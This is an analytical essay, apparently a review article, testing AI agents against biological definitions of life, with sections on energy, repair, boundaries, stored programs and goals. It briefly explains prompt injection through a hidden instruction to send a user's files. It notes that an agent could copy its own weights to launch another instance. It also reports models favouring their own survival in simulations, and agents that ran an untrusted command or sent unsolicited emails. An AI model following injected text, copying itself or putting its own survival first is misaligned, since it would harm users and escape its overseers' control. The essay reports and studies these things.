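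Ray's reply works better for some properties, such as copying, than for others, such as energy use. Information can be copied, so a copied program is as real as a copied letter. Ray treated the computer's processor as the energy source for digital organisms because nothing in memory changes without it, but he also wrote that the laws of thermodynamics do not govern these organisms. In that case, their "energy" is only an analogy. The computer itself uses real electricity and does obey those laws, which again raises the question of whether it is part of the unit being scored.

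The same distinction applies to what AI models write. A chatbot's convincing description of being hungry is real text, but it is not an instance of hunger.

### Tests on robots and AI systems

In *How to Define Life* (2019), Loike and Pollack offered a definition for deciding whether robots and synthetic organisms are alive. They defined life as the property of an organism with any genetic code that allows for reproduction, natural selection and individual mortality. They accepted that people could program robots to copy themselves and to shut down permanently, but ruled robots out because they do not sense mutations or undergo natural selection. Sensing mutations is an odd requirement, since selection can act on a bacterium whether or not it detects a mutation. Without that requirement, the case against robots rests only on their lack of natural selection, which depends on how people build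 them now, and Ray's programs already varied and competed. Loike and Pollack thought their definition drew a clean boundary, but it also requires mortality, which Gánti thought an individual could lack and still be alive.

Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025), in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, went further and ran experiments. They combined Koshland's pillars with NASA's definition and a dictionary definition that mentions growth, reproduction, functional activity and continual change. They called the result Life\*, and suggested a score:

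Life\* score = α × self-maintenance + β × emergent complexity + γ × self-recognition

Users set the weights α, β and γ according to their priorities, so two people could rank the same systems differently. Alavi and colleagues offer the formula as provisional.

They also matched each of Koshland's pillars to something in AI. For example, they took energy to be computing resources, and improvisation to be learning during use. Some of these functional matches are very loose. Sandboxing appears as both compartmentalization and seclusion, although Koshland separated the two. Alavi and colleagues exclude cars from Life\* partly because a car cannot counter wear without human help. People also retrain and repair most AI systems, so the same rule would count against those systems.

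Their test of self-maintenance used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They corrupted 5% of the training images by inverting them, so that black became white, and tried several ways for a network to detect them. With a fixed cut-off for suspicious images, the network either caught none of the corrupted ones or rejected nearly everything. A cut-off that adjusted itself during training did better, catching 60–70% of them, though most of the images it flagged were still clean. Alavi and colleagues compared these outcomes to a weak, an overactive and a balanced immune system. They then compared four methods:

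| Method | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that were corrupted | Share of corrupted images caught | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | – | 98.57% |
| Giving suspicious images less weight | 100% | 5% | 100% | 0% (none accepted) |
| Discarding images below a cut-off | 67.86% | 7% | 83% | 98.82% |
| Adding a "reject" category | 4.87% | 100% | 100% | 98.72% |

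The "reject" category worked almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of regeneration. During training, the researchers labelled the corrupted images as "reject", so the network learned an eleventh class alongside the ten digits, and an inverted digit is easy to tell from a normal one. The corruption also did little harm, since the network with no defence was still 98.57% accurate. Most importantly, no part of the network wore out or was replaced. In Koshland's example, the heart keeps working because the body rebuilds its proteins, whereas rejecting bad images can prevent damage but doesn't repair it.

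Alavi and colleagues based their other tests on the mirror test, in which researchers mark an animal's body to see whether it recognises itself in a mirror. They briefly trained two image networks on different sets of 5,000 digits and recorded each network's internal responses to images. A separate small module then had to distinguish pairs of responses from the same network from pairs that mixed the two networks. It was right every time, but each same-network pair was one response matched with itself, so the module could have succeeded just by checking whether the two responses were identical. When the researchers replaced half of a response with the other network's, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. Even then, it was the module that did the recognising, rather than the network it was supposed to test.

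For the chatbot version, ChatGPT-4, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Copilot each answered the same ten questions. The researchers pooled the 50 answers and asked each chatbot which set was its own. Each chatbot took the test once. Claude, Gemini and Copilot scored 100%, ChatGPT-4 scored 50% and Perplexity scored 25%. Perplexity's score meant that it found its own answers on the fourth guess, so the percentages seem to reflect the number of guesses each chatbot needed. If all five had guessed at random, three or more would have been right on their first guess in about 6% of such experiments.

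Alavi and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot might only be matching familiar wording, and they do not claim that it is conscious. Even a reliable result would be little evidence that a chatbot is alive, because self-recognition is not on the lists by Mayr, Koshland, or Farmer and Belin, and plants and bacteria live without it.

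## Energy, self-repair and boundaries

A running AI agent uses electricity, runs within limits that separate it from other programs, and often recovers from failures. Organisms also use energy, maintain boundaries and recover from damage, but they do much more of the work themselves. Eight items on the three lists concern these processes or the materials involved: Koshland's energy, regeneration, compartmentalization and seclusion; Farmer and Belin's metabolism, interdependence of parts and stability; and Mayr's unique macromolecules.

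For these items, the running agent means the model and its harness while they execute. The computers they run on count as outside support because one machine can serve many agents and keeps working when any one of them stops.

### Three senses of metabolism

The philosopher Boden (1999) concluded in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* that whether creatures that exist only inside computers could be alive depends on which of three senses of "metabolism" people mean. Boden's 1998 draft gives the argument in more detail.

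In the weakest sense of the word, a thing has a metabolism if it needs energy to exist and to go on existing as a unit. Creatures in a computer program qualify, since cutting the power destroys them. An active volcano might qualify too, because it would not exist without huge amounts of energy. Boden thought that "metabolism" normally means more than this.

A stronger sense of metabolism requires an energy budget, in which each individual receives or collects a limited supply of energy and uses it for its activities. Boden's example is Elmer and Elsie, two battery-powered robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950. They moved around the floor and interrupted whatever they were doing to recharge. Many simulations give their animals an energy level that rises with eating and falls with fighting, but Boden did not count these because the level is only a number in a program.

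Boden took the strongest sense of metabolism to be the one biologists use, in which an organism also spends energy on building and maintaining its own body. It has to make new molecules, store surplus energy, convert it into substances such as ATP that can power many different processes, and deal with the waste. The computer game *Creatures* simulated some of this. Its animals had 255 virtual chemicals and reactions that modelled the use of glucose, but no actual glucose. Boden concluded that metabolism in this sense is essential to life, and that neither virtual creatures nor the robots of the time had it.

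AI agents depend on energy. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured how much energy one agent used on 50 programming tasks. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, running on a single server. The server drew 1,406 watts on average and used about 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours) per task. That is about 710 food calories, roughly a third of what an adult eats in a day. The graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the model's calculations, used 56% of the power. The rest went to other processors, memory, fans and power conversion losses.

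The agent's power use also changed with its task. The GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model generated text. They drew about 150 watts while the agent ran tools, though the main processors stayed busy during that time.

The figure per task is probably higher than the energy an agent would use on a large commercial service. Luo and colleagues ran one agent at a time, and it used 63 times as much energy per token (a short piece of text) as the same server did when handling many chat requests together. Few other measurements exist for comparison. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review from November, calls the energy use of agents largely unexplored and warns that measuring only the main model call may miss much of it.

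The energy use of chatbots is better studied. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that replying to a 100-word message uses around 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy for developing the model. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, published in *Joule*, estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for efficient large-scale services. By Ostrovsky's figure, one of the programming tasks used as much energy as replying to about 1,400 such messages. The final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, and Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times more computing for experiments and failed attempts than for final runs.

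These figures show how much energy agents need, but they don't show that agents manage it. The agent in Luo and colleagues' test had no store of energy and drew whatever the server supplied.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that earned money and bought its own computing would come closer to having an energy budget. On the platform iLands, people create agents that look for paid work online. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, called its tokens "basically metabolism" in a statement that Smith (2026) reproduced in September. The tokens are a currency, and about 1,000 represent a dollar's worth of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent was spending about 230 a day. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover.

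At the time, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest. The others may not have been supporting themselves, because a starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days at the average rate of spending, and Tang wrote that the company was covering much of the cost.

Some of the agents do earn money. In October, iLands counted 77,508 active agents and gave examples of earnings, including $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel and a $105 contract for work on a business's online visibility. At the average rate, $25 would pay for more than three months of computing. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) gives a customer's account. But these are individual successes, and *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents emailing unsolicited offers of work to journalists, lawyers and academics, often saying that they were not making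 any money.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a condition for an agent to fund itself:

E[R] ≥ C<sub>inf</sub> + C<sub>tool</sub> + C<sub>cloud</sub> + C<sub>tx</sub> + C<sub>retry</sub>

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but we can't tell from revenue alone whether an agent covered its costs. In April 2026 they found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They add that an agent with plenty of money still stops if its hosting company shuts it down.

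An agent's balance pays for real electricity, and its computing can stop when the money runs out. The balance is therefore closer to a real energy supply than a simulated animal's energy level is. It is still not quite like a robot tortoise's battery, because money is not energy. The best existing cases have part of an energy budget, and people and companies supply the rest.

### Building a body

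No AI agent has metabolism in Boden's strongest sense. Electricity powers an agent's calculations, but people design its chips, factories make them, and technicians install them. Training is a little closer to growth. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that training turns electrical energy into the order of a trained model. Hintze also notes that language models already write code and training data for other language models, which could be a first step towards producing their own components. But this code and data usually go into a later model rather than maintaining the model that wrote them.

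Farmer and Belin's metabolism requirement is less strict than Boden's, because they accept that viruses use their hosts' metabolism. An agent similarly relies on a computer to turn electricity into activity, so it meets their requirement with outside support on both readings. It scores the same on Koshland's energy pillar, because the computer and power grid provide the continuous supply that the pillar requires.

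Mayr's macromolecule criterion concerns chemistry, and an agent has no chemistry of its own. A functional reading of the criterion could allow a different chemistry. Boden thought that a living body might not need carbon, though carbon may be the only element that forms enough stable and complex molecules. Boden also cites Eric Drexler's argument that any alien biochemistry would have to share some features with ours. Its molecules would move by diffusion and recognise one another by shape, and its components would be adaptive. Computer chips, by contrast, have fixed wiring, precise positions and inert components.

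The mark is still "not met" if the weights file is instead compared to a macromolecule. Mayr thought that macromolecules got their extraordinary properties from their size and complexity, and a file of 27 billion numbers is large and complex. But the comparison leaves out the chemistry that the item is about, and the weights' role in storing information belongs under Mayr's genetic program.

### Wear and repair

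Regeneration, in Koshland's sense, makes up for what a system loses through its own activity. A model's weights don't wear out this way, because reading them doesn't change them. The hardware wears out and can also fail suddenly.

When a server fails, monitoring software can move the work to another machine and technicians repair or replace the broken one, without needing anything from the agent. Companies keep spare capacity for such failures. A report quoted in the online discussion *google has released data on how much energy an ai prompt uses* attributes 10% of the electricity used for a typical Gemini prompt to idle backup machines.

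A damaged file is easier to fix than a damaged organ because storage software can compare the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the original contents, and fetch an intact copy if the two don't match. Smaller errors may never reach the model. The server Luo and colleagues used had error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can find and reverse a single flipped bit. An agent with access to its own files could run the checksum comparison itself, but it would still need a good copy and a working machine to put it on.

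The agent's working text is a better parallel to wear. Every step adds text that the model has to read, and Luo and colleagues found that later steps tended to take longer and use more energy. The agent's own activity causes this decline. A harness can reverse it by summarising or clearing the text, as Anthropic's harness for Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. This fills the role Koshland described, though engineers wrote the harness and decided when it should do this.

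Agents can also revise their own instructions, memory and code, but this is a less reliable form of repair. Qu and colleagues warn that such changes can damage abilities that previously worked. The body's repairs are imperfect too, as ageing shows, but replacing some of a heart's proteins does not usually stop it from beating.

AI agents score "not met" on regeneration under the strict reading, because Koshland meant that the system resynthesises its own worn constituents. Under the functional reading, they score "met with outside support", because the harness restores the agent's working state while people and other machines maintain the hardware and files.

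### Boundaries that others make

A cell makes and repairs the membrane that encloses it. An AI agent has several boundaries, but people and other programs make them. A file has a beginning and an end. The operating system gives each process, or running program, its own area of memory and protects it from other processes. A sandbox limits what code can reach.

In Hintze's experiments, small language models wrote out programs that ran in a strict sandbox to train new models. Each program had no network access, could not start other processes, and could write only in its own directory. These limits protected the computer from the programs and the programs from one another, much as a membrane keeps harmful chemicals out. But Hintze points out that, unlike cells, language models do not build their own boundaries.

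The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought this difference was fundamental. They defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-making, in which a physical system continuously produces both its components and its own boundary. According to Boden, they held that a network of chemicals that help to produce one another isn't alive if it is in a test tube, because the glass sets its boundary. Similarly, a sandbox sets the boundary of the agent running inside it.

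However, software can make its own boundary, at least in a simulation. In 1977, Milan Zeleny published a model in which simple units moved around a grid under about twenty rules. Some units were catalysts that turned nearby raw material into links, which joined into a closed membrane. Raw material could pass through the membrane but catalysts could not, and new links repaired any breaks. Zeleny, Maturana and Varela did not consider the simulation alive, because it did not produce a boundary in physical space. Still, it shows that AI agents lack a self-made boundary because their designers had no reason to give them one, not simply because they are software.

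Koshland's compartmentalization is "not met" on the strict reading, because a sandbox does not hold chemicals at the concentrations they need to react. On the functional reading it is "met with outside support", because the operating system and sandbox keep the agent's contents together and limit what gets in or out.

### Keeping processes apart

Seclusion means preventing interference between processes inside the boundary, as enzymes do in a cell. When Luo and colleagues tested their server with many chat requests, it answered about 20 at once using the same weights. The serving software similarly prevents interference by keeping a separate record for each request, so one person's question does not end up in another person's answer.

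Separation is much weaker within a single request. A language model receives the harness's rules, the user's instructions and the contents of a web page or email as one sequence of tokens. If someone hides the sentence "send the user's files to this address" in a web page, an agent that should only summarise the page may follow the hidden instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

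A conventional program can avoid the same mistake by keeping commands and data in separate places. In a language model, both pass through the same weights, and the model has to infer from the text which is which. Engineers put markers around outside material and train models to treat it as data. This helps, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and a well-written attack can still succeed. Prompt injection resembles a short circuit in Koshland's comparison with an insulated wire.

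Cells can make similar mistakes. Some poisons work because they are shaped like the molecule that an enzyme normally accepts. An agent with imperfect separation can therefore still get some credit, and engineers can reduce the risk by limiting which tools it may use after it reads outside material. On the functional reading, seclusion is "met with outside support", mainly because requests are kept separate from each other, as are processes. On the strict reading it is "not met", because an agent has no chemical pathways to keep apart.

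### Damage and disturbance

The parts of an agent clearly depend on one another, which meets Farmer and Belin's interdependence criterion. The harness has no model to call without the weights, and the model relies on the harness to run commands and read the results. Other parts are less vital. An agent that lost its search tool could often use operating system commands instead, but it would struggle to do the same work without either. In Luo and colleagues' test, these commands made up 46.7% of the agent's tool calls and searches 12.3%.

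Program code can be extremely sensitive to damage. Hintze had Claude Opus 5.5 write a 1,791-byte program that trained a small language model to write out the same program. Across three generations, the models produced 60 copies. Seventeen contained errors, and none of those worked as replicators. In one, the only important change was in the name of an output file, so the next stage could not find the trained model. Errors in comments, which a computer ignores, did no harm. A harness is also code, and a single wrong character in an important place can stop it.

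Small changes to weights usually do less damage. Engineers often compress a model by rounding its weights, which saves memory but loses some quality. Luo and colleagues used 16 bits for each weight, so their model's weights took up about 54 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up about a quarter of that.

Hintze tested eighteen models compressed to 4 bits per weight, with up to 30 billion weights each, and none wrote a working replicator. Two of seven open models that Hintze did not run locally succeeded, and they had 27 and 31 billion weights. This is weak evidence that compression caused the failures, because most of the compressed models were also smaller. But it shows why a model that still produces fluent text after compression may have lost some abilities.

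Luo and colleagues tested another kind of disturbance by limiting the power to each GPU while the model solved math problems. Lowering the limit from 600 to 400 watts did not slow the model. At 300 watts, it ran at about a third of its previous speed and used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 watts. The agent's environment can therefore change considerably without affecting its performance, but past a certain point performance falls sharply.

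Long tasks bring a further problem because an agent's earlier output becomes part of its later input. Qu and colleagues explain that a small early mistake can spread through the following steps until the result is wrong. Agents can also respond to an error message by trying another approach, which gives them some stability of their own. Which effect is stronger depends on the model and the task.

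Interdependence is "met" on both readings, because the parts depend on one another without anyone outside having to make them do so. Stability is "met with outside support" on both, because much of it comes from digital hardware, error-correcting memory and spare machines, although the weights and the agent's ability to correct mistakes also contribute.

### Whether an agent can die

For Farmer and Belin, the ability to die was only a sign of interdependence, so it does not affect the score. But people can stop agents and start them again. Hintze reports an argument by De Collibus that this counts against language models being alive, since switching one off and on does not make it dead and then alive. The philosopher Nicholson similarly argues that machines exist independently of what they do. A parked car is still a car, whereas an animal's body decays if its activity stops for long.

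Some organisms can stop too. Boden allowed that freezing might interrupt a spore's metabolism completely, but held that the spore would not be dead as long as it could metabolise again in suitable conditions. Maturana and Varela would not have accepted that an organism could pause completely and stay alive, because they held that a living system loses its unity and dies when it stops making itself.

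On Boden's view, a stopped agent is more like a spore than a corpse. If its weights, harness and records survive, someone can restart it where it left off. Unlike a spore, which becomes active by itself when conditions are right, a stored agent needs a person or another program to run it. iLands' "Deep Rest" is dormancy in this sense, so the name is more accurate than "death".

An agent can still end permanently. If someone destroys every copy of its records, nobody can resume that agent, even though the same weights may still run thousands of others. If every copy of the weights is gone too, nobody can restart any agent that relied on them. Copies make such loss less likely, but they create a problem that spores do not. Someone could restart the same saved agent on two machines, and after a few steps there would be two agents with different histories. If one then stopped for good, it would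 be unclear whether the original had died.

### The eight marks

| Item | Unit | Strict reading | Functional reading | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (Koshland) | Running agent | Met with outside support | Met with outside support | Electricity, and computers that use it |
| Metabolism (Farmer and Belin) | Running agent | Met with outside support | Met with outside support | Computers that turn electricity into the agent's activity |
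| Regeneration (Koshland) | Running agent | Not met | Met with outside support | Harness design, spare machines, file copies and technicians |
| Compartmentalization (Koshland) | Running agent | Not met | Met with outside support | Operating system and sandbox |
| Seclusion (Koshland) | Running agent | Not met | Met with outside support | Serving software, separate processes and limits on tools |
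| Interdependence of parts (Farmer and Belin) | Running agent | Met | Met | – |
| Stability under perturbations (Farmer and Belin) | Running agent | Met with outside support | Met with outside support | Digital hardware, error correction and spare machines |
| Unique macromolecules (Mayr) | Running agent | Not met | Not met | – |

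## Stored program, response to surroundings and purpose

An AI agent depends on outside help for its energy and repair, but it carries much of the information that guides its behaviour. Nine items on the three lists concern this information and what a system does with it. They are Koshland's program and adaptability; Farmer and Belin's pattern in spacetime, stored self-representation and functional interactions with the environment; and Mayr's complex organisation, quality, genetic program and unpredictability. All nine scores again apply to the running agent.

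### What an agent's program is

A living cell stores its program in DNA. An AI agent's program could be its weights, the code and data that produced those weights, or the instructions people give it.

A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and copies it for the new cell before dividing. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing machine could use a stored description in the same two ways. The machine follows the description to build its offspring, then copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it. Without the copying step, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

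A model's weights resemble DNA in that a computer reads them every time the model runs, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. But DNA directs the growth of an organism, whereas the weights are the result of training. In Hintze's self-replicating models, each model wrote out a program that served as a separate genome. The program described how to learn the next model's weights rather than listing them. Here, training corresponds to an organism's development, and the weights are more like the grown body than the DNA.

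The training code and data are closer to DNA as building instructions, but a finished model does not contain them, whereas almost every cell in an animal contains a full set of its DNA. The smallest Qwen3 model, for example, learned from about 36 trillion tokens but does not store them word for word.

Instructions are much shorter, but they can completely change what an agent does. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran for about twelve weeks without an assigned task. One of them, sami, wrote a blog and essays, while another, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the difference probably came from their instructions, memories and past interactions.

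However, instructions only work because the weights determine how the model responds to them. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues) mentions a different comparison, in which the instructions are the organism and the model is its environment.

| Stored information | What reads it | What it determines | Does the working system contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | The cell's protein and RNA machinery | Which proteins the cell can make | Yes |
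| Weights | The software that runs the model | How the model responds to any input | Yes |
| Training code and data | The computers that train the model | What the weights become | Usually not |
| Instructions | The model | What the agent tries to do, and within what limits | Yes |

Researchers have not settled on one of these comparisons. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's weights and architecture to a genotype, the information an organism inherits, but also describes a language model as a combination of its training data and its code.

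An agent meets Koshland's item on the functional reading, because its weights, harness code and instructions together make up an organised plan for its software. The strict reading also requires the plan to cover the ingredients that do the physical work, as genes do for proteins. An agent's files do not describe the chips it runs on, and the plans for those belong to the manufacturers, so the strict mark is "met with outside support".

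### Whether an agent can use its own description

Farmer and Belin's requirement of a stored self-representation is narrower, because the information has to represent the system itself. An agent's files do this in the sense that someone who has all of them can start the same agent on another machine. Farmer and Belin accepted a computer virus's code as a self-representation for a similar reason.

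But a model does not normally read its own weights. The computer turns the input text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The weights are used in this calculation but are not part of the input text, so a model asked for the value of its five-billionth weight could only guess. Similarly, people use the connections in their brains all the time but cannot list them.

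Hintze notes that an agent with command-line access to its own weights file could copy the file and launch a second instance of itself. It would not need to understand the weights, just as a cell copies DNA without understanding it. An agent that calls a model through a commercial service usually has no access to the weights, because the company keeps them on its own servers.

Agents can most easily read and change the part of their description that is text. In OpenLife, each agent had files named SOUL and IDENTITY that described who it was, and the harness loaded them whenever the agent started. The agents could rewrite these files to affect their later behavior. Masumori and colleagues call this a limited form of self-reconstruction. It does not change the weights, which hold far more information than the files.

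The agent scores "met with outside support" for stored self-representation on both readings. It has a stored description of itself, but it depends on other software to read the weights, and usually on people or other software to copy them.

The same files help an agent meet Farmer and Belin's first item, that life is a pattern rather than a particular material object. Early in the OpenLife experiment, the harness started a new session for sami every five minutes. The model had no memory of the previous session, so it worked out what it had been doing from notes. Sami later chose its name and rewrote its SOUL file to open with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". A pattern of text continued from one session to the next, and it could have continued on a different computer.

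Agents score "met" on this item under both readings, but it is one of the easiest to meet. A song meets it too, because its pattern can outlast any particular recording, and songs are not considered alive. An organism, unlike a song or an agent, replaces its own material while its pattern continues.

### Three ways an agent can change

An agent changes within one conversation because the text it works from grows. If a command fails, the error message becomes part of the model's next input, and the model can try something else. The weights stay the same, and the effect disappears when the harness clears the text. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a language model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

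Stored memory lets a change last beyond the conversation. The harness saves notes in files or a database and supplies the relevant ones later. In OpenLife, a language model broke each agent's experiences into short statements and judged how they were related. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's memory had 2,690 entries, including these statements, and 10,210 links between them.

Masumori and colleagues tested this memory with twelve questions and had another language model rate the answers. Answers found by following the links scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance, compared with 2.36 when the model read an index of the entire memory. Twelve questions are too few to show that the linked memory gives better answers, but following the links used only 721 tokens per question, compared with 20,226 for reading the index.

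The agents also stored what they learned from experience as text. A background process reviewed the results of their actions, and when the same lesson came up repeatedly, another process revised a file of advice on how to act. People can read and correct such a file, which they cannot easily do with weights.

Retraining changes the model's weights. In the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for a huge number of examples. The weights then usually stay fixed until the developers train the model again, and a new version affects every agent that uses it. Retraining is therefore closer to a change in the program between generations than to learning by one agent.

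Koshland's adaptability covers responses that leave the program unchanged, and an agent's weights stay the same when it reacts to an error or writes a note for later. If the agent's instructions also count as part of the program, editing them is arguably improvisation instead. But an agent can react to an error without editing its instructions, and that is enough for adaptability.

### Six agents over twelve weeks

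Most agents stop when they finish a task, so they give little evidence of how an agent copes with changing surroundings over long periods. The OpenLife agents ran from March to June 2026 and were still running when Masumori and colleagues wrote their paper. A language model is inactive between calls, as Nisioti and colleagues point out, so the harness activated each agent on a schedule. The logs contain about 70,000 model turns and 10,500 messages on the chat service Discord.

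The agents responded to several kinds of problems. When their frequent posts on public websites got little reaction, they posted less and wrote more distinctive pieces. One agent, liv, accepted a key to an online service from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking the sender. The agents later began recording how much they trusted each contact and checking results instead of relying on what others told them. When one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for paid work, the warning went to the other agents.

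They were much worse at supporting themselves. They began with a fixed balance of $600, and each model call reduced it. An agent that ran out was supposed to stop for good, but none earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 79, sami turned its essays into a book and put it on sale. Six days later a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

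The researchers created accounts, repaired failures and added new software throughout, often because the agents asked, so this was not a controlled experiment. The record shows that agents can keep responding to new circumstances for weeks, but not how well they would do without this help.

Adaptability is "met" on the functional reading, because agents change what they do when something goes wrong. On the strict reading it is "met with outside support". Koshland meant responses that help an organism survive, and the OpenLife agents' responses did not keep them running without the researchers' money.

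The functional interactions in Farmer and Belin's list do not have to secure survival, and even computer viruses were credited with them. Agents detect and respond to a much wider range of changes than those viruses did, and can also organise their own notes and working files. Agents score "met" on both readings.

Mayr's criterion of complex organisation is harder for an agent to meet. Agents have many parts that work together, but Mayr meant organisation that also lets an organism metabolise, grow and replicate. No agent builds and maintains a body, so the strict mark is "not met". Nisioti and colleagues add that lifelike features of agents, such as self-repair and division of labour, mostly come from their designers rather than from the interaction of simpler parts. OpenLife is a partial exception, because its agents worked out a way to vouch for one another's identity. On the functional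 reading the mark is "met with outside support", since engineers design most of the organisation and other machines help keep it working.

Agents meet the functional reading of Mayr's hallmark of quality, because sami's essays and uro's music differ in kind. They do not meet the strict reading, which requires differences that numbers cannot express, because people can compare two models weight by weight. Masumori and colleagues measured how distinct the agents had become by converting each piece of an agent's writing into 768 numbers and checking whether pieces by the same agent were close together. In writing that no message had prompted, the agents were barely distinguishable in early April but clearly different by mid-May. They stayed much alike in conversation with one another.

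### Whose goals an agent pursues

If someone asks an agent to repair a program, the agent may work towards that goal for hours. People disagree about whether the goal belongs to the agent or only to the person.

Barandiaran and Almendros require an autonomous agent to meet three conditions. It must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its norms, meaning what counts as good or bad for it, must come from what it needs to continue existing. It must also be the source of its own actions.

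Their example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium makes its own components and membrane. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it because of how the bacterium is made, and it does the swimming itself. By contrast, a nurse's care serves a hospital patient's needs, but it is not the patient's own action.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. People build and maintain the models, and engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces. A model also waits for a prompt before it does anything, but it fails the third condition only partly because its output becomes part of its next input, and tools and memory can extend this loop. They say a model learns from texts in which people pursue goals, so its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour without any concern for the result.

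Their claim that a model never notices a mistake unless someone prompts it is out of date, because agents now often find and correct their own mistakes during a task. But the conditions about self-maintenance and norms do not depend on such abilities, and a more capable agent could fail them just as clearly.

On a more permissive view, only what a system does matters. Nisioti and colleagues use "autotelic" for systems that can represent, generate, choose and pursue their own goals, and they include a bacterium's movement towards nutrients as a simple case. In some software, language models already propose their own goals. By this standard, sami's goal of publishing a book was its own, because nobody told it to publish one.

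OpenLife was partly an attempt to meet the stricter standard. Masumori and colleagues distinguish automation, in which a system pursues tasks that people define, from autonomy, in which a system's norms come from the conditions of its own survival. They meant the limited budget to provide such a condition. They also removed a default instruction that began "You have no independent goals" and another that kept the agents silent when nobody addressed them. The new instructions described the agents as artificial life.

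Before this change, the agents mostly reacted to messages. Afterwards, they sent a much larger share of their messages when nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes. The rise is weak evidence of independent goals, because the researchers had just rewritten the instructions to encourage this. They also made other changes and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects. People had also written the original instructions, so neither version shows what an agent would do without human influence.

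A simulation without an instruction to survive gives somewhat better evidence. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) found that every model they tested behaved in ways that favoured survival. Some models put their own survival first, some gave up resources for the group, and others concentrated on reproducing. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned these patterns from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive.

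If that explanation is right, the behaviour is real but its source is human. Evolution and upbringing supply people's basic drives too, as a defender of the agents could point out. But hunger helps to keep a person alive, whereas a model's weights remain intact whether its character in the simulation lives or starves. OpenLife also supports the explanation that the source is human. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that could solve a problem given to it as a task was much worse at finding and solving the problems that mattered for its own survival.

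Mayr's list does not require an agent to have goals of its own. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when explaining the behaviour of animals and plants, because those words bring in human psychology. He preferred "goal-directed", which he regarded as purely descriptive. A program that already exists directs the behaviour, so a future goal does not have to act backwards in time.

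Mayr also distinguished a goal, such as the adult that a fertilised egg develops towards, from a mere endpoint, such as a rainstorm stopping. An agent reaches a goal if it stops because the program it was repairing now passes its tests, but only an endpoint if it stops because its budget has run out.

In the passage on Darwin-L, Mayr attributed the programs of organisms to natural selection, which favours those that produce the right reaction to food, enemies and mates, and those that allow learning from feedback. Training also favours some responses over others, but engineers decide which ones to reward. Mayr's genetic program is "not met" on the strict reading, because an agent's program is not in DNA or RNA and natural selection did not produce it. On the functional reading it is "met with outside support", because a stored program directs the agent towards an end, but people shape the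 program and usually choose the end. Whether the agent also has a good of its own is a separate question.

### Fluent behaviour as evidence of life

De Collibus (2023), in *Are Large Language Models "alive"?*, argues that a language model's ability to write well does not show that it is alive, and that anyone who thinks it does has the relationship between life and intelligence backwards. Organisms were alive long before any were intelligent, and they evolved intelligence as a means of staying alive. A dust mite, for example, is plainly alive but cannot hold a conversation.

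Fluency could be evidence of life even though life evolved before intelligence. A trait that appears late can still be a reliable sign of what came before it, as feathers are a sign of a backbone. Until recently, anyone who could answer unexpected questions in fluent language was alive. Fluency is no longer a reliable sign of life because a model can be trained to write like a living person using what living people have written.

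With this addition, De Collibus's argument therefore shows that we can't infer life from fluency. It is weaker if it means that behaviour is irrelevant, because response to surroundings appears on all three lists. An agent that finds another way to complete a task after a website blocks it has shown some adaptability, however it acquired the skill. It earns credit for that item but none for metabolism or regeneration. De Collibus gives the opposite example of a tick, which reacts to only three stimuli and does far less than an agent, but builds and maintains its own body.

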